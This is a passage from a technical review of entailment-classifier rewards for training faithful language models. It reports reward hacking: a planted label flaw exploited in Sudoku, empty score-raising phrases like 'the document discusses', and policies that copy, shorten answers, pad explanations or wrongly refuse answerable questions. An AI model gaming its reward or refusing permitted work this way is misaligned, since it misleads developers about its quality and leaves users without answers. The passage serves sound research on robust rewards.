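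Step rewards also didn't make the models worse at reasoning in general. FaithRL raised the 1.5B model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 71.8% to 78.4%, while GRPO left it unchanged. In the GRACE experiment, step rewards improved answers at all three model sizes. These results are evidence against the worry that step rewards stop a model from thinking productively, but they don't show that penalising tentative sentences is harmless. Testing that would require training the same policy with and without an exemption for such sentences, which none of these comparisons did.

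GRACE defines a step as faithful if every claim it introduces is supported by the context or follows from it, so a step without claims is always faithful. To exempt such steps from the penalty, a developer could first identify the sentences that assert something about the source and send only those to the classifier. Unlike FSPO, this approach would still penalize an unsupported assertion, and unlike FaithRL, it would not penalize "Let me check the dates".

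### Use in a released model

Most of these experiments used small models and academic datasets, but at least one AI developer has reported using a similar reward for a model it released. In its technical report on Kimi K2 (July 2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes training a judge model to find sentences that make a factual claim without supporting evidence in the context, then using it as a reward model during reinforcement learning. Because the judge looks for factual claims, in principle it does not penalize plans and transitions. The brief description does not establish how much the reward contributed to the finished model's faithfulness.

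## When training exploits the classifier's mistakes

Scoring each sentence separately gives the policy more precise feedback, but it does not make the classifier's judgements more accurate. If the classifier gives high scores to some kind of unsupported text, training teaches the policy to write more of it. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted.

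### How rare mistakes become common

A classifier can do very well on a test set and still fail badly as a reward. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trace this to two weaknesses. One is spurious correlation, where a feature of the text correlates with a label without being the reason for it. Labelling errors or the choice of examples can cause this. The other is distribution shift, where the policy starts to write a kind of text that was not in the classifier's training data, and the scores for such text are close to arbitrary.

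Neither weakness matters much on a test set, where the affected texts are rare or absent. But during training, any such text that the policy samples gets a high reward, so the policy produces more of them in later batches.

Planting a known flaw in a classifier of ordinary text is hard, so Pang and colleagues turned Sudoku into a writing task. In a valid Sudoku, no row, column or 3×3 block of the 9×9 grid repeats a digit. They wrote each grid row by row as 81 digits, gave the policy between 36 and 80 of them, and had it write the rest. A simple program can check the finished grid, so the true quality of every output is known.

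The reward came from a small RoBERTa classifier that estimated the probability that a grid was valid. The researchers trained it on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Among those labelled valid, they planted 500 invalid grids, which made up 0.05% of the data. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test grids from the same mixture, but these carried the same labelling error, so accepting an invalid grid that ended in 7 counted as correct. When the researchers gave the classifier 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them.

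A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid got 74.7% of its grids right, despite the planted errors. Reinforcement learning started from a model trained by imitation and included a KL penalty. The average reward soon rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid, when a reward that high should have meant more than 80%. About 85% of the grids ended in 7.

Natural data can have the same effect. In another experiment, the reward for a translation model came from a classifier that predicted whether each word was part of a translation error. Experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in the classifier's training data as free of errors. After training, more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained an ellipsis, and their overlap with reference translations had fallen. In another run, the policy overused the word "conduct", producing phrases such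 as "conduct the military information". Pang and colleagues suspect that if a developer blocked these words, the policy would learn to overuse others, perhaps less obvious ones.

Pang and colleagues' experiment closest to an entailment reward used AgreeSum, a task in which one summary must be faithful to every article in a group. The reward was a faithfulness classifier trained on human judgements, which was 79% accurate. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues concede that an article may technically entail such a fragment. But because the classifier wasn't trained on summaries that short, its high scores are little evidence of whether they were faithful.

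All these experiments used small models, and the researchers aimed to show that the problem exists, not to measure how often it occurs. When Roit and colleagues used an ANLI-trained classifier, the share of summaries that only the classifier accepted barely rose during training. The Sudoku result shows that a classifier can have high test accuracy and still make mistakes that training exploits, but it doesn't show that this will happen with every entailment reward.

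### Mistakes in the policy's favour

A policy can only exploit mistakes that it can repeat. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this with a different kind of checker whose job was similar to an entailment classifier's. A four-billion-parameter language model explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. The program used ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A good explanation cites all the features that determined the decision and no others. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the researchers could compute exactly how good each explanation was.

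They then trained the model for 150 steps against deliberately weakened checkers, and recorded the exact score of every sample without using it for training. One weakened checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features could never lower this score, so the model added unnecessary ones to its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough. The weakened checker's score reached 0.940 on test cases, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.871.

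When the checker made random errors about which features an explanation cited, the training signal became weaker, but the policy did not learn to pad. In the original runs, errors in the policy's favour did 2.3 times as much damage as errors against it, relative to how often each checker ranked a worse explanation above a better one. The amount of damage varied a lot when the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and settings, but explanations were worse with the weakened checker than with exact training in all ten repeat runs, and clearly worse in seven.

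This is another reason to use a strict threshold for an entailment reward. It also suggests that before training, a developer could check whether the classifier's errors mostly raise the policy's reward and whether they share some feature that the policy could reproduce. These checks would add to the usual count of how often the classifier ranks an unsupported sentence above a supported one.

### Empty phrases that raise the score

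Entailment classifiers in common use do have errors of this kind. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined six ways of scoring a summary against its source. They began with features that reveal nothing directly about support:

- the overlap of word pairs with the source
- the share of names that also appear in the source
- the similarity in meaning between summary and source sentences
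- the shares of new words and new sentences
- the length of the source relative to the summary

A small neural network learned to predict human judgements from these features alone. On datasets it had not seen, it judged summaries of documents about as well as SummaC, QuestEval and UniEval (a model that rates text by answering yes-or-no questions), and it judged summaries of dialogue better than they did. It did worse than the support checkers AlignScore and MiniCheck, and worse than ChatGPT-DA, an OpenAI model prompted to give a score.

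Ramprasad and Wallace then trained similar networks to predict each metric's scores instead of the human labels. The predicted and actual scores had moderate to strong rank correlations, weakest for UniEval and ChatGPT-DA. Shallow features can therefore account for much of the scores. This does not prove that the metrics rely on them, because faithful summaries also tend to share more names and phrases with their sources.

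The researchers got more direct evidence by editing the summaries. They compared the scores of summaries with known errors to those of minimally corrected versions, and also tested edits that should not affect the score. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source, without fixing the error, raised the AlignScore and UniEval scores about as much as correcting the summary did. Rewording a summary with negations that kept its meaning lowered the scores of all six metrics. This fits a bias that models can learn from NLI datasets, where they treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

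Next they looked for phrases that raise scores by themselves. For each metric, they took the top-scoring fifth of summaries and listed the word pairs that were unusually common in them. From this list they built the sentence fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a second phrase asserting that the summary agrees with the document. They scored each phrase in place of a summary, then added it to the end of real summaries.

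| Metric | Type | After correcting errors | After adding either phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | NLI-trained classifier | Little or no rise | Rises |
| UniEval | Yes-or-no questions | Small rise | Rises |
| AlignScore | Support checker | Clear rise | Rises |
| MiniCheck | Support checker | Clear rise | Rises |
| QuestEval | Question answering | No change | Almost no change |
| ChatGPT-DA | LLM judge | Clear rise | Falls |

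On the four metrics that rose, the phrases alone scored on average more than 0.2 higher than the summaries they replaced. Adding the phrases to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors did. The phrases alone raised scores far more than replacing small summarisers with much larger ones had.

One summary stated that water has a "structural memory", and MiniCheck gave it 0.005. The phrase "The document discusses" scored 0.98 by itself, and the two together scored 0.49, almost exactly the average of their separate scores. Padding can therefore raise this score, as it can any mean of sentence scores. A reward that used the minimum would have stayed at 0.005, but it would not help if the policy wrote only the phrase.

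ChatGPT-DA was the hardest metric to manipulate. When the researchers had it explain its scores, it sometimes identified the added phrase as misleading. But it also gave higher scores when they replaced the summary with a disclaimer that interpretations may differ. A bland remark about understanding complex topics, however, lowered every metric's score.

These results show that the classifier can be exploited, but they don't show a trained policy exploiting it. Ramprasad and Wallace chose the phrases and added them by hand, and they did not train any model on the scores. A policy could plausibly learn to use such phrases, since the words come from summaries that models had already written, and a policy only needs to sample a phrase to learn that it raises the reward. The incentive is small, though, when a summary already scores 0.95. A developer can check for this kind of exploitation by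 listing the phrases whose frequency has risen most since training began and scoring them on their own.

### What the KL penalty can prevent

The usual defence is a KL penalty that encourages the policy to stay close to the anchor model, on the assumption that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on text like the anchor's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this defence can fail completely if some of the classifier's mistakes are large enough.

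In this analysis, the measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a text and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose a policy copies the anchor almost all the time, but with probability 10/t writes an output whose reward exceeds t. Its average reward then rises by about 10 or more, however large t is. Its KL divergence from the anchor depends on how unlikely such outputs are under the anchor. The table gives this divergence for two example distributions.

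| Probability under the anchor of a reward above t | KL at t = 1,000 | KL at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the policy can get an enormous average reward with almost no penalty while the average quality of its texts is no better than the anchor's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With a light tail, the penalty stays in proportion to the gain in reward. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, they prove that reducing the penalty's weight raises true quality without limit.

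The theorem about heavy tails proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models for heavy tails, neither an entailment classifier, and the scores appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-reward input they found 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

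An entailment reward avoids the catastrophe for a simpler reason, which is that it has an upper limit. A probability cannot exceed 1 and its logarithm cannot exceed 0, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. A developer who used the classifier's raw output without converting it to a probability would lose this guarantee.

The bound limits the reward for a bad text, but not how often the policy writes it. Suppose the classifier gives 1 to any answer containing a certain meaningless phrase and 0.5 to all others, and the anchor uses the phrase in one answer in a thousand. The best policy, which weights the anchor's answers by exp(reward ÷ β), would use the phrase in 1.2% of answers at β = 0.2, in 13% at β = 0.1 and in 96% at β = 0.05. A faithful answer that scored 1 would become more likely by the same factor. The penalty therefore slows good and bad changes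 alike, and no value of β stops only the bad ones.

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is also doubtful. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for very good and very bad texts but has random errors for middling ones. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, choosing the texts with the most extreme scores selects middling ones. An entailment classifier's errors also depend on the text. They are more common for small additions of names and roles, especially when the classifier learned the added fact in training, as with Ambassador O'Malley.

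In experiments, the penalty has helped only partly. Pang and colleagues used it throughout, but in the Sudoku runs they chose the strength that gave the highest reward, which favours a weak penalty. In a separate translation experiment, the policy became more repetitive even under a strong penalty. *Copying Is Not Grounding* reports that, with a MiniCheck reward, the penalty stopped copying from rising, but answers became shorter and emptier and refusals more than doubled.

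### Combining several copies of a classifier

An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five classifiers wrongly accepts a certain kind of sentence 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will accept it less than 1% of the time, but if all five make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent reward hacking, including with an entailment reward. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each model on ANLI five times with different seeds. This gave 25 classifiers per size, with very similar accuracies on validation data.

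| Classifier size | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 86.7 | 0.9 |
| 770 million | 88.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 91.3 | 0.5 |

Each ensemble had five members, which either came from different pretraining runs or shared one and differed only in later training. The researchers combined the members' scores using methods such as the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the reward when members disagree. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model already trained on XSum. The researchers evaluated the results with a larger ANLI classifier that had an accuracy of 92.9%.

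In similar tests with reward models trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, the ensembles helped noticeably. When a three-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the evaluator preferred its choice to an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of models from different pretraining runs raised this to 90.0%, and an ensemble from a single pretraining run raised it to 87.3%. Reward models with similar accuracy often ranked different summaries best, so averaging their scores removed some individual errors.

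On XSum, the entailment ensembles were only slightly better than individual classifiers, and it made little difference whether their members shared a pretraining run. With the ensemble and with each individual classifier, the summaries quickly became shorter during training, and the share of tokens that were numbers fell.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the entailment reward let all the policies find the same easy strategy of writing short summaries. They also suggest a general reason why ensembles fail. An ensemble's members disagree about borderline cases, which lowers the score, but far from their training data they may all extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

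Classifiers can favour short summaries without making any mistake. Deleting a claim can never make a supported summary unsupported, so any classifier, even a perfect one, should rate "Profits fell" at least as safe as "Profits fell by 12% to £40 million". Averaging several classifiers can remove errors that differ between them, but it can't remove this preference, so the incentive to include the figures has to come from another part of the reward.

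### Requiring different metrics to agree

Classifiers that work in different ways should share fewer mistakes than copies of one design, which is why averaging three methods worked well on the TRUE benchmark. Ye and colleagues used this idea to build training data, and also gave the policy fewer chances to find the classifiers' mistakes.

The method has a language model write two nearly identical summaries of each document. The first is the most probable summary found by beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. The second is either the second-best result of the same search or the summary produced by always choosing the most likely next token. Because the two summaries differ in only a few words, a difference in their scores is more likely to reflect a difference in facts than in style or length.

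The method then scores the summaries with SummaC, which uses NLI, and SBERTScore, which measures how similar their sentences are in meaning to those of the source. If the two metrics give different summaries the higher score, the method discards the pair. This removed 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The method uses only which summary each metric scores higher, so the developer does not need to put the two scores on a common scale or weight them.

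The model then trains on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike the reinforcement learning described so far, DPO uses a fixed set of texts. The model does not write new summaries for scoring during training, so it cannot learn by trial and error which summaries the metrics score highly. It can still learn any systematic bias in the labels.

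The table gives each model's average score from AlignScore, which had no part in choosing the pairs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | XSum, before | XSum, after | Reddit posts, before | Reddit posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 406 million parameters | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 7 billion | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

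The two older models improved most on XSum, while the newer ones, which started higher, gained 0.7 to 2.6 points. These figures are slightly favourable because Ye and colleagues report results for the better of the two ways of making pairs. They also used ChatGPT to classify errors, and it labelled more summaries as fully correct after training.

Using two metrics was safer than using one. When the pairs came from beam search, LLaMA's score on XSum fell from 86.1 to 85.0 with SBERTScore alone. It rose to 87.5 with both metrics, and to 88.7 when pairs on which they disagreed were also discarded. Discarding those pairs raised AlignScore in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and type of pair, and lowered it in the other five. Near-identical pairs mattered more for BART on XSum. Replacing them with pairs in which one summary came from random sampling reduced its final score from 86.6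 to 72.0.

Agreement did not remove the pressure to omit details. When ChatGPT compared the summaries for overall quality, it preferred the starting model's in seven of eight comparisons. Its explanations indicated that those summaries had more detail, while the trained models had dropped details that risked being wrong. Ye and colleagues regard some of this detail as unnecessary, but the pattern resembles what happened with the ensembles. A summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to be penalized by an NLI metric, and a similarity metric may not lower its score if the remaining sentences stay close to the source.

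The held-out check is not fully independent either. AlignScore and SummaC both gave higher scores to Ramprasad and Wallace's empty phrases, so a policy that learned to score well on one by exploiting its mistakes might also score well on the other. Ye and colleagues also did not compare their method with reinforcement learning on the same metrics, though they tried the latter in early experiments. They found that the policy often lost abilities it already had unless both the policy and the metric were large. Their results therefore support preference training with two metrics as a more stable option that takes less compute, but do not show that it resists exploitation better than a well-tuned reward would.

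None of these defences corrects a mistake that all the available classifiers share. Pang and colleagues recommend correcting such mistakes by collecting new human labels on the policy's latest outputs, retraining the classifier on them, and repeating this as the policy changes. In the Sudoku experiment, a few hundred correctly labelled grids ending in 7 would probably have been enough to expose the flaw. With real documents, each round requires people to read long sources carefully, and the cost limits how often a developer can do it.

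## When supported text is useless: copying, short answers and refusals

Even a classifier that judges every sentence correctly can train a model to give unhelpful answers. A source supports any sentence that the policy copies from it. It can also support a one-line answer that leaves out most of what the reader asked about, and a refusal makes no claim about the subject that could be wrong. The policy can earn a high reward in any of these ways without becoming more reliable when it writes in its own words.

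*Copying Is Not Grounding* measures how far training pushes a model toward copying, short answers and refusals. Its reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the supplied passages support, according to the support checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. A sentence counts as supported if the checker gives it a probability of support of at least 0.5. The models were prompted to answer in their own words, to use only the passages, and to say so if the passages did not contain the answer.

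### Why copying raises the reward

The researchers call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in stretches of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Any other sentence is authored. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, and let s_c and s_a be the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker accepts. The reward is then

R = ρ · s_c + (1 − ρ) · s_a = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)

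The reward equals the support rate of authored sentences plus the copied share times the difference between the support rates of copied and authored sentences. If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, the policy raises its reward each time it copies a sentence instead of writing one.

Suppose the checker accepts 80% of the sentences the policy writes itself and 95% of those it copies. If 40% of sentences are copied, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.86. If 70% are copied, it rises to 0.905, even though the policy's own sentences are no more reliable. To reach 0.905 without copying more, the policy would have to raise the acceptance rate of its own sentences from 80% to 87.5%.

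The researchers sampled eight answers per question from four untrained models. On ASQA's ambiguous questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Across the four models and four sets of questions, it rejected sentences the models wrote themselves between 1.8 and 8.1 times as often as copied ones.

Some of this could come from classifiers' known bias towards word overlap, but human annotators found a similar gap. In RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the unsupported parts, 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Copying is safer, so even a perfect classifier would reward the policy for doing it.

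### How each defence moved the problem

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with plain GRPO, then tried several ways to stop it from copying. They also tracked vacuous sentences, which the checker accepts even when given only the question. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous as a reply to a question about a song. The table gives results on ASQA, where exact match is the share of short reference answers that appear in the model's response.

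| Training | Reward | Exact match (%) | Length (words) | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) | Vacuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
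| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. Copying nearly doubled, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and exact match fell by 18 points. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no authored sentence. Copying cannot explain the whole rise in reward, because at the untrained model's support rates an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score only about 0.96. Shorter answers probably account for much of the rest, since a policy that writes one sentence instead of several can leave out the ones less likely to be supported.

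After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B hardly copied, but its output was even less informative. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8 and its exact match was 0.5%.

The KL penalty replaced the extra copying with refusals and shorter, emptier answers, and some of the refusals were unjustified. For example, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B was asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, California does not tax winnings from its own lottery but does tax winnings from elsewhere. After training with the KL penalty, the model replied that the passages did not contain the answer.

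A stronger penalty would not solve this, because it slows good and bad changes alike. Suppose the anchor is equally likely to write a fully copied answer, which scores 1.0, and an informative answer, which scores 0.9 because one of its ten sentences is unsupported. At the researchers' setting of β = 0.04, the best policy would write the copied answer about 12 times as often as the informative one.

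The copy penalty reduced the reward in proportion to the share of copied words. The researchers set its weight to the support gap on the training questions, 0.071 for this model, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the trained model refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. Refusals contain no copied text, and the average reward was so high that the checker must have classified most of them as supported. Across all the models and test sets, 47.2% of refusals after this training were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part, according to another language model that read them.

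DPO also increased copying, even when the researchers chose pairs of answers with almost equal amounts of copied text so that the preference could not depend on copying.

An earlier paper, *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023), reports the same pattern with different rewards. Rewarding a model only for factual explanations led it to repeat itself. When the researchers added a reward for varied vocabulary, the model began to leave its explanations unfinished.

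### Authored-sentence credit

*Copying Is Not Grounding* proposes a remedy called authored-sentence credit (ASC), which rewards the policy only for sentences it writes itself. ASC changes which sentences earn a reward in GRPO and what each sentence's reward is compared with.

1. The policy samples eight answers to a question, and a program splits them into sentences.
2. The copy test gives zero credit to any copied sentence.
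3. The vacuity test runs the checker with the question in place of the passages. A sentence that the checker accepts gets zero credit.
4. The support test runs the checker with the passages. If the probability of support p is above 0.5, the sentence earns 1 + log₂ p. Otherwise it earns zero.
5. The program subtracts the average credit of all the sentences in the eight answers and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in a sentence receives that sentence's result as its advantage.

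The formula in the fourth step scores a sentence 0 when the checker's probability is 0.5, 0.58 when it is 0.75, and 1 when it is 1. The policy therefore gains more from sentences that the checker gives a high probability than from sentences that barely pass.

The table compares ASC with plain GRPO on an invented group of two answers, each with three sentences. The checker accepts all three sentences in answer A and two in answer B.

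| Sentence | Checker's score | Credit | ASC advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, copied | 0.98 | 0 | −0.98 | +1 |
| A2, vacuous | 0.97 | 0 | −0.98 | +1 |
| A3, authored and supported | 0.95 | 0.93 | +1.25 | +1 |
| B1, authored and supported | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1.06 | −1 |
| B2, authored but unsupported | 0.10 | 0 | −0.98 | −1 |
| B3, authored and supported | 0.80 | 0.68 | +0.65 | −1 |

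GRPO makes the copied and vacuous sentences in A more likely and the two good sentences in B less likely. This also happens with real answers. When the researchers applied GRPO's rule to the untrained models' samples, it raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences it affected, 58.8% of the vacuous ones, and 75.5% of the authored sentences that passed both other tests. The reward for a whole answer therefore gives the policy almost no information about which supported sentences it copied.

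With ASC, a sentence that fails any test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any other sentence earns credit. Deleting B2 would raise B's GRPO reward to 1 but would not raise the credit of B1 or B3. This guarantee covers only sentences that fail a test. It does not limit the number of sentences in an answer, and a close paraphrase counts as authored.

### Results in 20 settings

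The researchers trained four models on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on five sets of questions, three of them held out from training, giving 20 settings. Gemma-4-31B, a language model that was not used in training, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. A held-out version of MiniCheck counted the supported authored sentences per answer. The table shows each model's average across the five test sets.

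| Model | Training | Unsupported authored sentences (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 7.0 | 2.2 | 29.8 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | ASC | 5.4 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.9 | 1.1 | 38.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASC | 10.9 | 1.6 | 24.8 | 0.7 |
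| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 24.9 | 0.9 | 40.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ASC | 16.1 | 1.6 | 24.5 | 2.5 |

In every setting, the error rate of authored sentences fell, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose, by a median of 46%. The absolute gain depends on the starting point, and was under two percentage points for the Qwen models and about seven to nine for the Llama models. The drop in error rate was statistically significant in 14 of the 20 settings.

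The researchers compared ASC with three other rewards: the share of supported sentences with a KL penalty, the same reward with a copy penalty, and a reward that scored each sentence separately but did not test for copying or vacuity. They defined a shortcut as a rise of more than three points in copying, vacuous sentences or refusals, or a drop of more than 15% in length. Training with the alternatives led to a shortcut in 55 of 60 cases, while training with ASC led to none. Scoring sentences separately was not enough to prevent copying, since the policy trained that way copied more than the untrained model in every setting. It had a slightly lower average error rate than the ASC policy on both Llama models, but it copied far more and wrote fewer supported sentences of its own.

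Human checks support the main result. For each of 250 questions, annotators compared one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before ASC with one from after it. They found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before ASC and 24.8% after. The human checks matter because the held-out MiniCheck model is closely related to the checker that supplied the reward.

The evidence that readers would prefer the new answers is weaker. Two language models compared whole answers and chose ASC over the untrained model 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The policy with a KL penalty beat the untrained model about 43% of the time, and the one with a copy penalty beat it between 31% and 35% of the time. Human annotators preferred ASC in 22 pairs and the untrained model in 12, and saw no difference in 41. ASC's lead among the annotators could be due to chance. ASC therefore reduced errors without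 making the answers worse overall, unlike the two penalties.

### Which parts matter, and what ASC misses

The researchers removed or changed one part of ASC at a time on Qwen3.5-9B to see what each part contributes. The training data did not include ExpertQA, the set of specialists' questions. The last three columns are averages over the five test sets.

| Version | Errors, ASQA (%) | Errors, ExpertQA (%) | Supported authored sentences | Copied words (%) | Vacuous (%) |
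|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| No copy test | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
| No vacuity test | 5.2 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| One advantage per answer | 5.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| Credit of only 0 or 1 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 |

Without the copy test, the policy copied more than the untrained model had. Its error rate on ASQA fell, but it also wrote fewer supported sentences of its own. It may have copied where writing its own sentence risked an error. Removing the vacuity test doubled the error rate on ExpertQA. The benefit of the graded credit is the least certain. Replacing it with 0 or 1 raised the error rate on all five test sets, but by less than a point, and two runs of full ASC with different random seeds differed by about a point on ASQA.

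A policy could evade the copy test by copying just under half of each sentence. The researchers found no sign of this. After training, 9.2% of authored sentences had between 40% and 50% of their words copied, down from 11.3% before. Close paraphrases also became rarer in 17 of the 20 settings.

ASC doesn't test whether a sentence is relevant to the question. When asked about the tax on lottery winnings, the trained Qwen3.5-4B correctly explained the state and federal rules, then added a sentence about whether jackpot winners can take their money at once or over 30 years. That sentence has nothing to do with tax, but it passes every test because the passage supports it and the question alone does not. ASC also depends on the checker for both its vacuity and support tests. The researchers have tried it only on models with up to nine billion parameters.

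### Fewer claims per answer

The pressure to write less does not come only from entailment classifiers. T5's summaries of BBC articles became shorter with a classifier as the reward, and Wang and colleagues had the same problem with an LLM judge. Their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, split each long answer into claims and checked them one by one. The reward was

R = all claims supported (1 or 0) − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty

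The format penalty is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty is 1 for an answer that gives only what the question requires, 0.5 for one with some relevant additions and 0 for a rich, comprehensive one.

The researchers trained two small models and tested them on questions about long documents. For Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, the share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from 35.0% to 82.3%. The share of claims that were supported rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Multiplying these figures gives a drop from about 2.1 to 0.3 unsupported claims per answer, and from about 12.1 to 5.9 supported ones. Training therefore removed more than three supported claims for each unsupported one. The number of claims also fell by about half for Qwen3-4B, from 8.5 to 4.5.

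The density penalty was too small to prevent this. A bare answer that is certain to be fully supported earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A rich answer earns 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is higher only if it has more than an 80% chance of being fully supported. If it adds ten claims and their errors are independent, each claim must be at least 97.8% likely to be supported.

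Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies. In the first, a judge compared the new answer with the original model's answer and rewarded the new one if it was more informative, without considering accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge still preferred the shorter answers because the original model's long answers contained so many hallucinations. The second remedy rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests. The researchers also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims, which changed accuracy only marginally.

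Rewarding detail can also cause a model to drift off topic. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions without a source and checked its claims through web search, so their experiment concerns factuality. In an early run, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law instead, and listed many correct facts about it.

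Their reward combined three quantities. With F supported claims out of T in total, it was

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term measures precision, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance and general quality. Adding 1 to T already gives a small incentive to include more claims, since a response with one correct claim scores 0.5 and a response with nine scores 0.9. The table shows averages over six tests. GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last column, while a smaller model made the comparisons used during training.

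| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

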